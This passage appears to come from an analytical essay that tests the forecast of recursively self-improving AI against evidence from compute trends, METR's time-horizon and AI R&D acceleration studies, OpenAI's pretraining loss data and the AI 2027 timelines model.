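The largest machines grew so quickly because their builders kept adding processors. TaihuLight had 10,649,600 cores (TOP500, 2016), and each performed at most about 12 billion operations per second. A program whose steps have to run one after another would have gained little from the additional cores. Growth has also slowed since then. El Capitan, which took first place in November 2024, ran Linpack at about 1.74 × 10^18 operations per second, 14 times Summit's speed in 2018, which amounts to one doubling every 20 months.

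The date also depends on what the computer is doing. On a second test, which moves much more data, Summit reached only 2.93 petaflops, according to TOP500 (2019). Yudkowsky's estimate of the brain's speed was 34 times higher, and at eighteen months per doubling, computers would have taken until 2027 to reach it. Nobody knows which test is more like what a brain does. The brain's speed is even less certain. With Moravec's figure of 10^14, the largest machines would have matched the brain in about 2005 at their average rate of growth.

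None of these dates marked the arrival of an AI that could do research, because nobody had the software for one in 2018, which supports Chalmers's warning about software. The forecast therefore failed in 2021, when AIs were supposed to take over the research and start the feedback loop. This failure counts heavily against predicting when AI will arrive from an estimate of the brain's computing power. It doesn't test whether computing power would race upwards in the three years after AIs took over the research, because they haven't yet done so.

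### What AI now does in chip design and AI research

AI has begun to improve the hardware and software it runs on, although the gains from any one improvement can be small. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests pick the best. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google planned to use the simpler circuit in a coming version of its AI chip. It also sped up one part of the training code for Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. It would take about 69 gains of that size to halve the training time.

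AI now does far more of the work of writing software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. Staff wrote all their code by hand until 2023, then copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 let agents edit whole files. Agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, in which AIs build and train their successors, is dated "20XX".

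In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day as before. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, still argued from this figure that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive, under standard economic assumptions about how people divide their time.

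AIs do worse at deciding what is worth doing. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The AIs were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train AIs most easily on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and a computer can't check a choice of research direction. Yudkowsky's fourth premise, that AIs reach human equivalence and take over the research, is partly true today, since AIs do a large share of the work but people still direct it.

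### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

METR spent several months inside Anthropic trying to measure the feedback. It estimated that the company's AIs have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thought AI's own work probably accounted for most of the speedup.

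Outsiders can't check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The remaining public evidence is mainly a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's scores on an index of many tests. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause of the acceleration.

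In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in a comment on the running page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models had a twofold acceleration in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that acceleration, because they weren't yet good enough to help. Anthropic's acceleration looks much the same but came about a year later. It may simply be the result of Anthropic adopting the same training method later.

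Other evidence fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates the general speed-up to the arrival of reasoning models, and finds no speed-up on one of its four measures. Popst, commenting on an AI forecast, pointed out that the speed-up began at least eighteen months before AI coding help was much use to researchers. Popst suspected that the speed-up was temporary, because the companies were expanding new training methods from a very low base. Such methods can grow quickly at first, but soon become expensive to expand.

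I. J. Good's feedback loop and a one-off improvement would both speed up progress, so a single increase in pace isn't enough to distinguish them. In a feedback loop, each increase helps to cause the next, whereas after a one-off improvement progress settles at the new pace, which is how nostalgebraist describes both companies' records. Anthropic's scores are noisy and cover a little over a year, which is too short to decide between the two explanations. METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not, so its view deserves some weight, but the public record supports a one-off improvement about as well as feedback.

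### Algorithms and OpenAI's pretraining loss

Better algorithms and data let a company train an equally good AI with less computing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this by training small models with the methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better model design by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, efficiency for these small models rose about 44-fold in six years, doubling every 13 months on average. A six-year average can't show whether the doubling time has shortened.

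OpenAI provided better evidence in November 2026, when it published its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

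The sevenfold faster fall in loss is the largest acceleration in any of the public data, and it directly concerns the algorithms and training of AIs. But Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines with one bend between them, which describes a change from one steady pace to another. Yudkowsky's argument requires the pace to keep rising. Loss also doesn't double, so a sevenfold faster fall doesn't mean that some doubling time is seven times shorter.

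The bend may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of human research and a backlog of computing power all at once. This would explain both the slow progress before the bend and the fast progress after it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but thinks any explanation based on AIs doing research should have to do better. That seems right, since we would expect a sudden jump from delayed work but not from gradually improving AI helpers.

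The measurement is also in doubt. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces, which can shift the scores, and it admits that the test sample is small. Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely but possible.

Even an accurate loss figure leaves out much of what an AI can do, because it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explained this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published his company's curve. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a capability index as 127 and 149.

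Since February 2026, the loss has fallen much faster than before, but the indexes of ability have kept to their earlier trend. As a possible explanation, METR's researchers suggested in December that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR had reviewed this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual research.

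Yudkowsky wrote of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Similarly, people could forecast his own figure of 10^17 quite well without learning what a computer of that power would be able to do.

### The length of tasks that AIs can complete

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon. METR gives people and AIs the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The measure describes how hard the tasks are. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they need fewer steps, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. So AIs already have something like the speed advantage in the 1996 argument, but the time horizon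 doesn't measure it.

The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, broke the trend down by year and found that the doubling time had fallen. An early-2026 post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, gave an even shorter doubling time. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that METR also revised its set of tasks in January 2026, and that this revision alone shortened the estimated doubling time for the years since 2023.

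| Period | Doubling time | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | METR |
| 2024 | 185 days | Greenblatt |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | Greenblatt |
| Since 2024 | about 3.5 months | *METR time horizons now 10x year* |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | METR |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | METR |

This is the clearest case of a doubling time getting shorter. The last two rows are a reason for caution, because a new choice of tasks cut the doubling time by a fifth without any change in the AIs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and that METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

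Errors in those human times may have little effect on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long raises the whole curve without making it steeper. The check couldn't account for the possibility that METR biased the times by hiring stronger people for the harder tasks.

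Each doubling may also represent a different amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks to work out how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on the time a person needs to do it. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. An AI can therefore go from three-minute tasks to thirty-minute tasks much more easily than from thirty-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. While AIs were advancing through the range where difficulty hardly rises, their doubling time would have looked short even if they were improving at a constant rate.

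METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. The later, faster figures could change that result, but measurement has become harder. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks gave no reliable measurements above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially, which is also what one would see if AI were not yet shortening the doubling time.

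### The same series in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its timelines model includes a case with the same mathematics as Yudkowsky's argument, applied to the length of tasks instead of the speed of computers. Each doubling of task length takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before, so the doubling times again add up to a finite total. The table gives this total for a first doubling of four months.

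| Each doubling is shorter by | Total, as a multiple of the first doubling | Task length becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 6.7 years |
| 10% | 10 | 3.3 years |
| 20% | 5 | 1.7 years |
| 50% (Yudkowsky's series) | 2 | 8 months |

This assumption largely determines the answer. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and the goal is for AIs to manage tasks of one working month, or 167 hours. With ordinary exponential growth, getting there takes 3.7 years from one-hour tasks and 9.6 years from one-second tasks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it takes 2.7 and 4.3 years. Starting with tasks 3,600 times shorter then adds only about a year and a half, and task length reaches infinity after exactly five years from either starting point. The forecast depends much less on what AIs can do now than on the 10% figure, which is hard to measure.

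There is a reasonable defence of the infinity that wasn't available to Yudkowsky. No computer can be infinitely fast, but an AI that could finish any task a person could, however long, would have an infinite time horizon by definition. It is also plausible that tasks stop getting much harder as they get longer, since someone who can run a one-year project probably needs few new skills to run a two-year one. It is therefore sensible for a model to include the possibility that doubling times shrink. This argument doesn't support any particular rate of shrinking, though, and METR's comparison of curves found no sign of shrinking up to March 2025.

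The authors have since changed their forecasts more than once, most recently because of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from the report that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. That put progress five months ahead of the original scenario. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that AIs able to replace a company's whole research staff would arrive before 2029. By November, all of them thought 2027 was likely.

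Lifland and colleagues' new forecast no longer depends on an infinite series. One method assumes the recent pace continues without further acceleration, and it still gives the second half of 2027. Another extrapolates from the staff's own reports of how much AI helps them and gives the middle of 2028. The full model, which includes the feedback, gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure. They could not firmly explain why the model had been too slow, and they warned that they had written the update quickly. The first method is the most robust of the three because it would still hold if the recent speed-up turned out to be a one-off, provided the new pace lasts another year.

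Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such forecasts overrate what AIs can do in real work. He compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AIs. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations of METR's trend put the time horizon at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

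A constant gap would only delay the forecasts. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either forecast implied, so the gap was widening. The widening is harder to reconcile with a shrinking doubling time than the size of the gap is, although four months of data from one company could easily be misleading.
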